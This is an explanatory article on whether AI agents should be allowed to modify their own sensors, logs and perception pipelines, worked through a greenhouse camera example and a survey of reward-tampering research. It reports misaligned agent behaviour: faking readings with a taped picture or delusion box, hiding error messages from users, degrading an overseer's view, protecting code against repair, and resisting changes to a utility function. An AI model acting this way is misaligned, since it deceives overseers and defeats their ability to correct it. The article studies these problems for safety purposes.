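# When an agent should be allowed to modify its own sensors and perception pipeline

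## What an agent's perception consists of and how it can change

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Its perception pipeline is everything between the world and the agent's beliefs, such as a camera or microphone, the code that cleans up the signal, and the files that hold the result. An agent that can act on the world can usually act on this pipeline too, for example by wiping a lens or covering it. Some changes help the agent do its work, while others only make the work look better than it is. An upgrade is a change that the people in charge ought to permit. Tampering is a change that weakens the link between the readings and what the designers want them to measure, beyond the variation the designers intended. It is hard to decide which changes count as upgrades and which as tampering.

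Agents like this already tend small gardens. *I gave an agent a lakehouse and control of my garden* (de la Torre, 2026) describes one that waters two square metres of cabbage, broccoli, lettuce and spinach. It uses a camera and eleven sensors, which measure conditions such as soil moisture, leaf wetness and rainfall. *An Interactive Tomato Farm Overseen By AI* (Bos, 2026) reports on a hobby project by Gerd Nicolay in which four AI models use camera feeds and humidity records to jointly decide how to care for tomato plants.

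### States, readings and rewards

Take a simpler greenhouse, where an agent watches rows of plants through a single camera. The state of the environment is whether each plant is dry or healthy, regardless of what anyone knows. An action is anything the agent can do, such as watering a plant or waiting. The agent cannot access the state directly. Instead it gets a reading, which here is either an alarm or no alarm. The observation function is the rule that turns the state into a reading, and it can be random. Suppose that each plant is dry with probability 0.3, and that the camera raises an alarm for 80% of dry plants and 10% of healthy ones. Reward is a number that scores the agent's results, and the agent chooses actions to collect as much of it as possible over time.

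Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the standard mathematical form of this picture, the partially observable Markov decision process. It has six parts:

- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s
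- Ω, the set of possible readings
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of reading o once action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing. The readings do not have this convenient property. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building, to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If it responded only to its latest reading, it would do the same thing in every spot that looks alike. It needs memory, and the model supplies this as a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and reading the agent revises it:

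b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability the agent assigned to each state before the reading. The factor O weights that probability by how likely the reading is in that state, and the division makes the results add up to 1. If the plant's condition does not change in the meantime, an alarm raises the probability that it is dry from 0.3 to 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77, while no alarm lowers it to 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09. A second alarm after the first raises the probability to 0.96 if the errors in the two pictures are independent.

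In this model, Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions gains information but arrives later, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. The formula works only if the agent knows O, which the textbook model holds fixed.

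Real cameras do not stay fixed. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Alexei's input and output channels are clear and separate from the game, while Emmy has no such boundary and is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings. The greenhouse agent is in Emmy's position, since its camera is one more object in the greenhouse, exposed to dust and drips and within reach of whatever arm does the watering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) writes the reading at time t as O(Sₜ; Θₜ), where the extra term Θₜ is the setting of the sensor, which the agent's actions can influence. Some variation in the setting is harmless, as when an agent turns its head and gets a different view of the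 same room. The paper calls a change tampering only when the agent pushes the setting outside an intended range.

### The stages of a perception pipeline

The single letter O hides several pieces of machinery, and an agent can alter each of them for perfectly dull reasons.

The sensor is the first part of the pipeline and turns light, heat or moisture into a signal. People usually change it physically, by cleaning the lens or fitting a better one.

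Preprocessing comes next. In the greenhouse, software might correct for the evening light, average several frames, score how far the leaves droop, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. People usually adjust that threshold, and they often have good reason to raise it. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments* reports that about 80% to 99% of hospital monitor alarms are false or a nuisance, and links the excess of alerts to slower responses and missed emergencies. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) studied an intensive care unit that changed the default alarm settings on its cardiac monitors and gave its nurses extra training, which together were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Nobody would call this tampering, even though the new settings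 reduced what the monitors would report.

A parser then converts the output into a form other software can use, such as "row 3, plant 7, alarm". When a camera update changes the date format, the parser has to change too, or the readings stop arriving. A careless repair can hide failures. If the new parser skips every line it can't interpret, no alarm arrives whether the plant is healthy or the camera is broken.

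The log is the record that people and programs consult afterwards. Most edits to it only trim routine messages to keep it readable, but a very similar edit can be harmful. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software for a user and can send error messages to a location that discards them. The user then can't distinguish a failed installation with its error hidden from a system that the assistant never touched. The paper also describes the opposite tactic, in which the assistant clutters the output with overly long logs.

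The last part is memory, where the agent keeps its belief state or its notes. The agent may replace a month of old readings with a summary to save space. In principle this loses nothing, since a properly computed belief state already contains everything that past readings can reveal about the present state. To compute it properly, however, the agent must have used the error rates that the camera had at the time of each reading. If a summary treats readings from before and after a change of lens alike, it will be wrong, and nobody can correct it once the originals are gone.

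Changes at different stages can have the same effect. Someone who looks only at the log sees the same thing whether the threshold is raised, the parser drops weak alarms or a filter removes those alarms from the log. The changes differ for anyone who uses the output of an earlier stage, so it matters who uses a reading and at which stage they get it.

### Who uses a reading

A reading can have three users. The agent's planner uses it to choose the next action. The reward function is a program that uses it to compute the agent's score. The overseer, the person or system responsible for judging the agent's work and its proposed changes, relies on it to find out how things are going.

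In the textbook definition, the reward R(s, a) depends on the state itself. No working program has direct access to that state, because it too must learn about the plants through some instrument. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the reward that the designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on goals about the world instead of the agent's inputs, illustrates the gap with an agent whose task is to put an apricot on a plate. A human watches and presses a reward button on seeing the apricot. The agent could interfere at several points in this process to get the reward without providing the apricot. It could make a fake that fools the human, gain control of the button, change how a press registers as input, or take over the reward input altogether.

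An agent whose planner and reward function share a channel has some protection against this. A false reading that increases the reward also misinforms the planner, and Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may need the information for its later choices. The protection is modest, because an agent that can permanently secure full reward with one false reading won't need accurate information afterwards. If the channels are separate, the agent lacks even this protection. The agent in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gets its reward as a distinct part of its input, so with a "delusion box", a device for replacing its inputs with any it chooses, it can fake the reward and still receive true information about everything else.

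The overseer normally has their own observation channel. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI assistant who receive different observations, where the assistant's actions can affect what the human observes. A separate channel is a useful check as long as the agent cannot interfere with it. If it can, the separation works against the overseer, because the agent can degrade the overseer's view while keeping its own intact. Lang and colleagues analyse that situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's comparisons of its past behaviour. When people see only part of what happened, they prefer the behaviour that looks best in the part they saw, and the training favours it.

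### Three changes to the greenhouse camera

The greenhouse agent could alter its camera in three ways. It could fit a new lens, so that the camera raises an alarm for 95% of dry plants and 5% of healthy ones. It could raise the alarm threshold, which would lower the rates to 50% and 2%. Or it could tape a picture of a healthy plant over the lens, so that the alarm never sounds.

Suppose the designers give the agent a reward of 1 for every plant check without an alarm and 0 for every check with one, on the reasonable thought that a quiet camera means healthy plants. If h is the alarm rate for dry plants and f the rate for healthy ones, the expected reward per check is the chance of no alarm:

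1 − (0.3 × h + 0.7 × f)

For the current camera, this is 1 − (0.24 + 0.07) = 0.69. The table gives the same calculation for each change, and the expected errors among 1,000 plants, of which 300 are dry.

| Camera | Chance of no alarm | Dry plants missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.69 | 60 | 70 |
| New lens | 0.68 | 15 | 35 |
| Higher threshold | 0.836 | 150 | 14 |
| Taped picture | 1 | 300 | 0 |

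The picture gets the highest reward, followed by the threshold, the current camera and the new lens. The options with higher rewards also miss more dry plants. In every thousand checks, the new lens catches 45 more dry plants than the current camera but prevents only 35 false alarms, so it raises ten more alarms, which lowers its reward. A flawless camera would score 0.70, barely above the current one, so the reward hardly depends on accuracy.

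If the agent kept every plant watered, its reward would be only 0.9, because the present camera would still raise false alarms for 10% of them. The picture gives a reward of 1 and uses no water. The threshold change is harder to judge. It cuts false alarms from 70 to 14 but leads to 90 more missed plants, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose a plant than to waste a watering.

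The damage also depends on whether the overseer knows about the change. An overseer who assumes the old error rates will take silence to mean a 9% chance that a plant is dry, when the true figure with the picture in place is 30%. An overseer who knows about the picture learns nothing from the camera but will still believe 30%. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that a human who knows the assistant's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, can keep calibrated beliefs even while the assistant interferes with the observations. The human becomes less certain, but the probabilities they assign still match how often the things they believe turn out to be true.

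### Why a flat rule fails

Forbidding the agent to change its sensors would be the simplest safeguard, but it would rule out useful changes such as the new lens. It also wouldn't keep the observation function constant, because a camera that nobody may clean gets worse as dust gathers on its lens. Read strictly, the ban would even stop the agent from turning its camera. A looser reading would still allow the worst change, because the agent could stand the picture on a stick a few centimetres in front of the lens without touching the camera. Everitt and colleagues make the same observation about pictures in front of cameras. The camera would still show whatever is in front of it, but its relation to the plants would have changed.

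Emmons and colleagues prove a theorem that raises a less obvious objection. The best possible assistant, one that fully shares the human's goals, must sometimes take an action that gives the human less information, even though another action would have had the same effect on the world and left the information intact. This can happen when the assistant knows something that the human does not and can communicate it only through its choice of action.

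Letting the agent change whatever it likes is no better, as the greenhouse figures show. The agent doesn't need ill will to tape up the picture, since it only has to compare 1 with 0.69. Mistakes about perception are also harder to catch than other mistakes. If the agent waters the wrong plant, the next reading will probably reveal it, but an overseer who wants to know whether the camera has gone wrong may have only that camera to check with.

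A workable rule therefore has to separate the lens from the picture, and have something to say about the threshold. Researchers have proposed five ways to do it:

- An agent whose goals concern the plants themselves, and not the alarms, has no reason to fool its own camera, so it can decide for itself which changes to make.
- What matters is whether the agent can gain reward by pushing the sensor outside its intended range, and designers should build agents for which no such causal route exists.
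- A change is an upgrade if anyone could reproduce the old readings from the new ones by adding noise, because then no reader has lost anything.
- An agent may change how it learns the answer to a question so long as it cannot use the change to push the expected answer in a direction it prefers.
- The decision belongs to an overseer who judges each proposed change on evidence that the agent does not control.

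## The view that the right goals make permission unnecessary

Sensor tampering may simply be a symptom of a badly chosen goal. The greenhouse agent gains by taping a picture over its lens because its reward counts quiet checks. Suppose its goal were instead to water the dry plants and leave the healthy ones alone. It would score 1 for each plant it treated correctly and 0 for each it didn't. If it acted on every alarm from the present camera, it would make 130 mistakes in a thousand plants, for an average score of 0.87. The new lens would raise the average to 0.95, while the higher threshold would lower it to 0.836. With the picture over its lens, the agent could do no better than leave every plant alone, which would score 0.70. This ranking is the reverse of the one under the old reward.

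The new goal can even determine whether the agent should raise the threshold, provided it includes how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wasted watering is twice as bad as a missed dry plant, the camera at its present threshold gets 200 penalty points per thousand plants (60 for missed plants and 140 for false alarms). Raising the threshold reduces the total to 178, so the agent should raise it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent should not raise the threshold.

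More generally, an agent can always ignore a reading and act as it would have without it, so accurate information cannot lower its expected score if getting it uses no resources. An agent that cares about the plants therefore has the same reason as its overseer to keep the camera accurate. It also usually knows more about the camera, so asking for permission would only slow it down.

### Four agents and a delusion box

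Ring and Orseau analyze what happens when an agent's goal concerns its inputs. Their delusion box is a function d from observations to observations. The world produces a true input oᵉ, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary act in the world. The box initially passes every input through unchanged.

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected future utility. It predicts what will follow using a prior ρ, which assigns a probability to every program that might be generating its inputs. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists. They present their results as "statements" supported by arguments because they could not rigorously prove every one.

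Their reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so it expects at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it expects at most P × r + (1 − P). The box is certainly the better choice when

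P > P × r + (1 − P)

which rearranges to P × (2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

With the greenhouse agent's original reward of 0.69 per check, the threshold is about 0.76. If the agent kept every plant watered and earned 0.9, the threshold would rise to about 0.91. An agent that earns more without the box therefore needs to be more confident in the box before switching to it. Both estimates are biased against the box, so the agent may start using it sooner than it would at these thresholds.

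The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the goal is a record of three quiet checks in a row, which would take eight steps of honest work but only three with the box. The agent will use the box if P exceeds 2 to the power 3 − 8, or 1/32, so a 4% chance that the box exists would be enough.

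The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It makes roughly −log ρ(q) errors while learning an environment q with prior probability ρ(q), because each error rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. The agent needs fewer errors to learn that there is a box than to learn everything about the world that contains it. If worlds with a box had a combined prior probability of one in a thousand and the true world had a prior probability of one in a billion, the agent would make about 10 errors before it was confident that the box existed and about 30 before it knew the whole world. Once confident, it programs the box to output something predictable and never makes another error.

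The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments that fit its history h, so it tries to rule out as many as it can. While the box feeds it inputs that the agent programmed, the agent learns nothing that would distinguish one world with a box from another. Real observations can rule out more environments, so the agent has reason to leave the box off.

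Ring and Orseau give this argument only for a knowledge-seeker that already knows its environment. Such an agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly, although its utility still depends on the prior. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave the same way, but do not prove it. They also claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it might still experiment with it occasionally. On this basis, they suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI.

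### Curiosity and noise

A knowledge-seeker of this kind can get stuck on random noise, because it favours inputs that it cannot predict and no input is less predictable than noise. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, places several knowledge-seekers in a grid world with a tile that emits random signals. Two of them, which seek unpredictable inputs, stop exploring and watch the tile, while a third explores normally.

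The third agent seeks information instead of unpredictability. It values an observation by how much it expects the observation to change its beliefs about which environment it is in. An agent that already knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, but the toss will teach it nothing about the coin. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced this version and showed that it does not treat noise as information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two kinds of agent have the same goal in environments without randomness.

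The noise objection has a good answer, but an agent running a greenhouse needs more than curiosity. An agent that only wants to learn would fit the new lens, and might also let a row of plants dry out to see how the camera responds. It would have no reason to water them afterwards.

### When the agent's code can change

So far the agent has been able to change its inputs but not itself. Ring and Orseau next place its code inside the world, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. Each action now has a third part, the next version of the code, and the world returns the version that will actually run.

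For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They then consider a simple case in which the reward-seeker's code can be replaced only by a "simpleton", a program that sets the box to output no reward. While its original code runs, the reward-seeker sets the box to give full reward. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code survives, so the best reward-seeker behaves just like the best survival agent. Since it fakes only the reward, it can use its other inputs to look out for threats, such as an overseer who tries to repair its code.

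The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are in a more awkward position, because they must also replace their ordinary inputs, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. The prediction-seeker needs information to stay safe, but gathering it leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since it must stay intelligent to keep learning, but it doesn't become a survival agent because survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

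One way to try to prevent these problems is to require proof before any rewrite. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that rewriting immediately would yield higher utility than leaving the code alone. It reasons from axioms about its hardware, rewards and environment. Because leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, the program does not automatically adopt the first small improvement it finds.

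Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that the Gödel machine's rule would not stop an agent from using the box. They give no argument, but Schmidhuber's definitions suggest one. The machine's usual utility is the expected sum of its future reward inputs. In one of his examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two specific input bits both equal 1. A box that sets those bits to 1 satisfies the axiom, so the machine could prove that a rewrite to use the box is beneficial. It might not need a rewrite, because programming the box is an ordinary action in Ring and Orseau's model. The rule guarantees only that changes serve the stated utility, whatever that is. It can also block good changes, because the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, as Schmidhuber concedes.

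### Moving the goal from readings to the world

A better safeguard would have to change what the agent maximises. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from it. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, has its own utility function, which it applies to its whole history of actions and observations.

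Because the history includes the agent's actions, a quiet camera can count as good news after watering and as worthless after taping. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) names this as the main advantage of utility functions over reward. But a designer who scores histories directly would have to foresee every way an agent could produce a misleading one. It is more natural to score the plants themselves and treat the history as evidence about them.

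Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, shows how to do this in two steps. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h, weighing how well each model fits against how probable it was to begin with. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, such as which plants were dry and when. The agent scores each history with u_q, weights the score by the history's probability given everything the agent has done and seen, and adds up the results.

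Hibbard tests the idea on two small worlds. In one, the agent directly observes a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 each time it guesses the next value correctly. If it watches the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also flip a switch and choose its own observations, but it leaves the switch alone because it would no longer be able to follow the variable and its average would drop to 0.5. The result is the same in the other world, where the agent has to infer a variable it never observes directly.

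Such an agent scores well only when it can estimate the state of the world accurately, so it needs to keep observing. Hibbard adds that the same motive may lead agents to improve their ability to observe. With this addition, the argument covers upgrades as well as tampering, as the view requires.

Hibbard argues from examples and does not claim to prove the result for a broad class of agents. If the world is deterministic, an agent that has learned it perfectly no longer needs to observe it, and its goal then gives it no reason to avoid the box. A slowly changing greenhouse might be almost this predictable for hours at a time. The agent's model is also only as good as the history it was learned from, which could include a forged memory. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* later used causal diagrams to analyse goals of this type, called belief-based rewards.

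### Judging future selves by present goals

Even an agent with a goal about plants could rewrite the goal. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in their 2016 paper with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug allows it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. If each step counts for 0.9 times the one before, the rewrite promises 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in all. Nothing can beat that, so it makes the change.
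- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its way of choosing actions could never change. The rewrite seems to make no difference, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what its altered self would do. A successor that is satisfied with every position has no reason to win, so it rejects the rewrite.

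Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then in the histories it actually goes through, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had earlier proved a weaker result for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement.

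The theorem covers the utility function but not the readings that feed it. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The view therefore needs both results. Hibbard's approach gives an agent reason to keep its readings accurate, and judging the future by its present goals gives it reason to keep those goals.

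The proof also assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions will modify it. There is still no full theory of agents that are part of their own world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that treats itself as outside its environment. In the variant they examine most closely, the agent predicts its own actions as well as its inputs. They prove that this agent can fail to learn a world that only repeats each action back to it, if an adversary picks the actions. They view a variant called reflective AIXI more favorably, but it has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle improving itself.

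### Writing a goal without naming a sensor

Someone still has to tell the agent what a healthy plant is. The agent has no model when it starts work, so its designers cannot point to the right variable in it. Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a specification, using text, pictures or measurements, and letting the agent look for something in its learned model that matches. He admits that the specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

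It would be worse if the goal matched the wrong thing. If the designers specify health with photographs, "the plant is healthy" and "the camera shows green leaves" fit them equally well. An agent that settles on the second has a goal about its camera, which the taped picture would again satisfy. A goal defined on the agent's model also depends indirectly on its sensors. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a model-based utility depends on the entire history, because the agent infers the model from it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) add that the agent applies the utility function to its own internal representation of the world, which designers may be unable to read in a neural network.

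The best reply is that the agent will at least contain a model of its environment to work with. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that if an agent performs almost optimally across a sufficiently general range of tasks, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment by querying it. This is true even if the agent acts randomly and sees only part of the world. But the theorem doesn't show which part of the model represents health.

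Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, come closer to that problem. They ask when a concept in one model must also be recoverable from another model that makes the same predictions, and they prove that two conditions are enough. First, the concept must account for everything that two sets of observations have in common, so that the sets are independent once its value is known. Second, each set must reveal that value by itself. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, since any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it and the details of separate portions are otherwise unrelated. They also show that no weaker conditions would give the guarantee.

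Dryness might qualify if the agent can check it thoroughly in two independent ways, such as with a long series of pictures and with a soil probe. One reading from the greenhouse camera is far from enough. It reduces uncertainty about whether a plant is dry from 0.88 bits to an average of 0.53 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell show that their results still hold with small errors, but they warn that a suitable concept does not always exist.

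### When a better model replaces the old one

Even if the designers get the goal right, the agent may replace the model in which they wrote it as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything.

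An agent that cared only about its inputs could avoid the crisis, since these stay the same when the model changes, but that is the kind of goal that leads an agent into the delusion box. De Blanc prefers to translate the goal into the new model. He looks for a function φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. Because the match may be inexact, φ can spread one new state over several old ones. He chooses φ, and a second function from old states to new ones, so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible, both in how actions change the state and in what the agent would sense.

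In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matches each old end with the same end of the new corridor and splits the new middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. This preserves the goal, since the right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0.

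De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would be too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors never change, and he leaves the case of replaced sensors to later work. That is the case that matters here, because a new camera that reports leaf temperature gives the greenhouse agent inputs that its old model did not include, and a reason to build a new model.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests that the change would be safer if the agent ran the old instruments alongside the new camera for a while. The theorem requires the two models to agree about some shared observations, though they can differ about others. Running both gives the agent shared observations to use in translating its goal, and it may have nothing to check the translation against if it removes the old instruments first.

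### If the goal is slightly wrong

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies to worries about bad models by arguing that such models cause simpler disasters first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is a fair point, but it doesn't address an agent with an excellent model and a slightly wrong goal.

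Such an agent is hard to correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change its utility function, because the change would make things worse by its current standards. Those standards may also need revision. London and Mohseni (2025) note that the strongest arguments for maximising expected utility assume that an agent's values are stable. They find that agents who refine their values do better, both individually and as a group, than agents who simply maximise.

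Dewey proposed letting the agent learn its values by keeping a pool of possible utility functions and updating their probabilities as evidence arrives. This makes the goal easier to correct but gives the agent a new reason to interfere with its sensors. Everitt and Hutter explain that the agent may distort the evidence to favor a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

Small errors in a fixed goal can do damage without any deception. For example, the greenhouse designers might regard a missed plant and a wasted watering as equally bad, but mistakenly write a goal that treats the watering as twice as bad. The agent then raises the alarm threshold because doing so serves the goal it was given. It still models accurately what the camera can detect, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Missed plants rise from 60 to 150 per thousand, while alarms fall from 310 to 164. An overseer who doesn't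 know about the new threshold would see fewer alarms and think the greenhouse was doing better.

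## The causal view of tampering

Even designers who are unsure whether they have written the right goal can often tell whether an agent would gain anything by altering its camera. They can work this out from a causal influence diagram, a graph of the agent's decisions, the variables those decisions affect and the agent's utility, without knowing any of the probabilities. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses them to predict what a system will try to do if its designers train it to maximise a given objective.

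### Reading a causal influence diagram

Every node in the diagram is a variable of one of three kinds:

- A square decision node is a choice the agent makes, such as whether to water a plant.
- A diamond utility node is a quantity the agent tries to make as large as possible, such as its reward for a check.
- A round chance node is anything else that matters, such as the plant's condition, the camera's setting or the reading.

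A solid arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so a process that runs over time needs new nodes for each step. To turn the diagram into a full model, designers add the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. The agent then chooses the policy for its decisions that has the highest expected total utility.

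Take a greenhouse agent with a single decision, whether to tape a picture over its lens:

picture or no picture → camera setting → reading → reward

plant → reading

An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it leads to reward. The agent can have such a goal for a variable X only if its decision can affect X and X can affect its utility. In the diagram, X must therefore lie on a directed path from a decision to a utility node, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forward. The camera setting and the reading both lie on such a path, but the plant doesn't because this agent has no way to water it.

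In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues make the idea exact. Let U be the agent's utility when it acts optimally. Let U(X_d) be its utility if everything stayed the same except X, which takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent knows,

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

This agent does best by taping up the picture, which gives an expected reward of 1 per check. If the camera setting alone reverted to what it would have been without the picture, the expected reward would be 0.69. The two values differ, so the agent has a control incentive on the setting.

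They then prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if X lies on a directed path from the decision to utility. The "only if" direction has a short proof. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to utility, changing X doesn't change utility. In both cases, the two expectations are equal.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. For every diagram with such a path, some set of probabilities would create the incentive, but the real probabilities may not. For example, if the reward function gave 1 for every check regardless of the camera's reading, the arrow from reading to reward would have no effect.

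### From the action to the reward

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues apply this rule to the sensor setting Θ, which an agent tampers with by pushing it outside its intended range. An action at time 1 can change the reward at time 2 either through the state S or through Θ:

A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

In the diagram, watering a plant affects the reading O₂ through the upper path, and taping up a picture affects it through the lower one. The reward function receives only O₂, so it can't distinguish a healthy plant from a picture of one. The paper concludes that an ordinary reward-maximising agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its readings.

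The main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It can see only four squares, above and to the right of its own, and the reward function uses the same view to count the diamonds in the goal area. Two special squares control the sensor. Each time the agent steps on one, a fake diamond appears somewhere in its view, and the other square adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

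The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds, so that they fill its view, and then walking to the goal area. It doesn't need to move a real diamond.

### Who sets the intended range

In the grid, the intended range is obvious because any fake is outside it. A greenhouse has no such clear line, and the diagram doesn't supply one, so designers have to decide how much the link between plants and readings may vary.

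A causal definition of tampering also has to specify which link is being tampered with, because a picture in front of the lens leaves the camera itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues focus on how the reading relates to the features the task is about. In a footnote, they loosely define that relation by what the reading would be if someone had changed the feature a moment earlier.

Designers can measure this by letting a healthy plant dry out and seeing how much more likely an alarm becomes. With the present greenhouse camera, the probability rises from 10% to 80%, a difference of 70 percentage points. The new lens increases the difference to 90 points, and the higher threshold reduces it to 48. The difference falls to 0 if the agent tapes a picture to the lens or props one up on a stick.

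The measurement resolves the objection about pictures, but the designers still need to set a range. A camera that the agent has turned towards the door also gets 0, and the agent may have a good reason to look there. Raising the threshold is tampering if the designers require at least 60 points, but not if they require only 40. The new lens could also fall outside a range that the designers wrote with only the old one in mind. It would be odd to call that tampering, because the harm that Everitt and colleagues describe is a weaker link between reward and task, and the new lens makes the link stronger.

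The definition therefore depends on a judgement from outside the theory, but the path rule doesn't. If no path leads from the agent's action through the sensor setting to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to move the setting to any value, inside or outside the range. Designers can try to remove the path even if they can't agree on the range.

### When better information is the only motive

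The new lens and the picture both change the camera's setting, so the path rule alone doesn't distinguish them, but a further result does. Everitt and colleagues point out that if every path from a reading to the agent's utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for influencing the reading is to make it more informative about something else. The reading can affect the agent's utility only by informing those decisions, and a false reading would make them worse.

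*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes incentives for direct control from incentives for information. Its example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become fitter. The system can't observe the person's physical activity, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. It would benefit from directly controlling physical activity, since exercise makes people fitter. It would also benefit from a firmware update that makes the step count more accurate, but only because it could then give better advice. It would gain nothing from forcing the step count to show a particular number.

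The system also receives an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count. Improving this estimate doesn't help the system, because the estimate can't contain any information that the step count doesn't. Similarly, a greenhouse agent that receives a daily summary of readings it already has would have no reason of its own to keep the summary accurate, even if the overseer relied on it.

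Whether the result protects the greenhouse camera depends on who uses its readings. If the planner and the reward function share one camera, two paths lead from the reading to reward:

reading → reward

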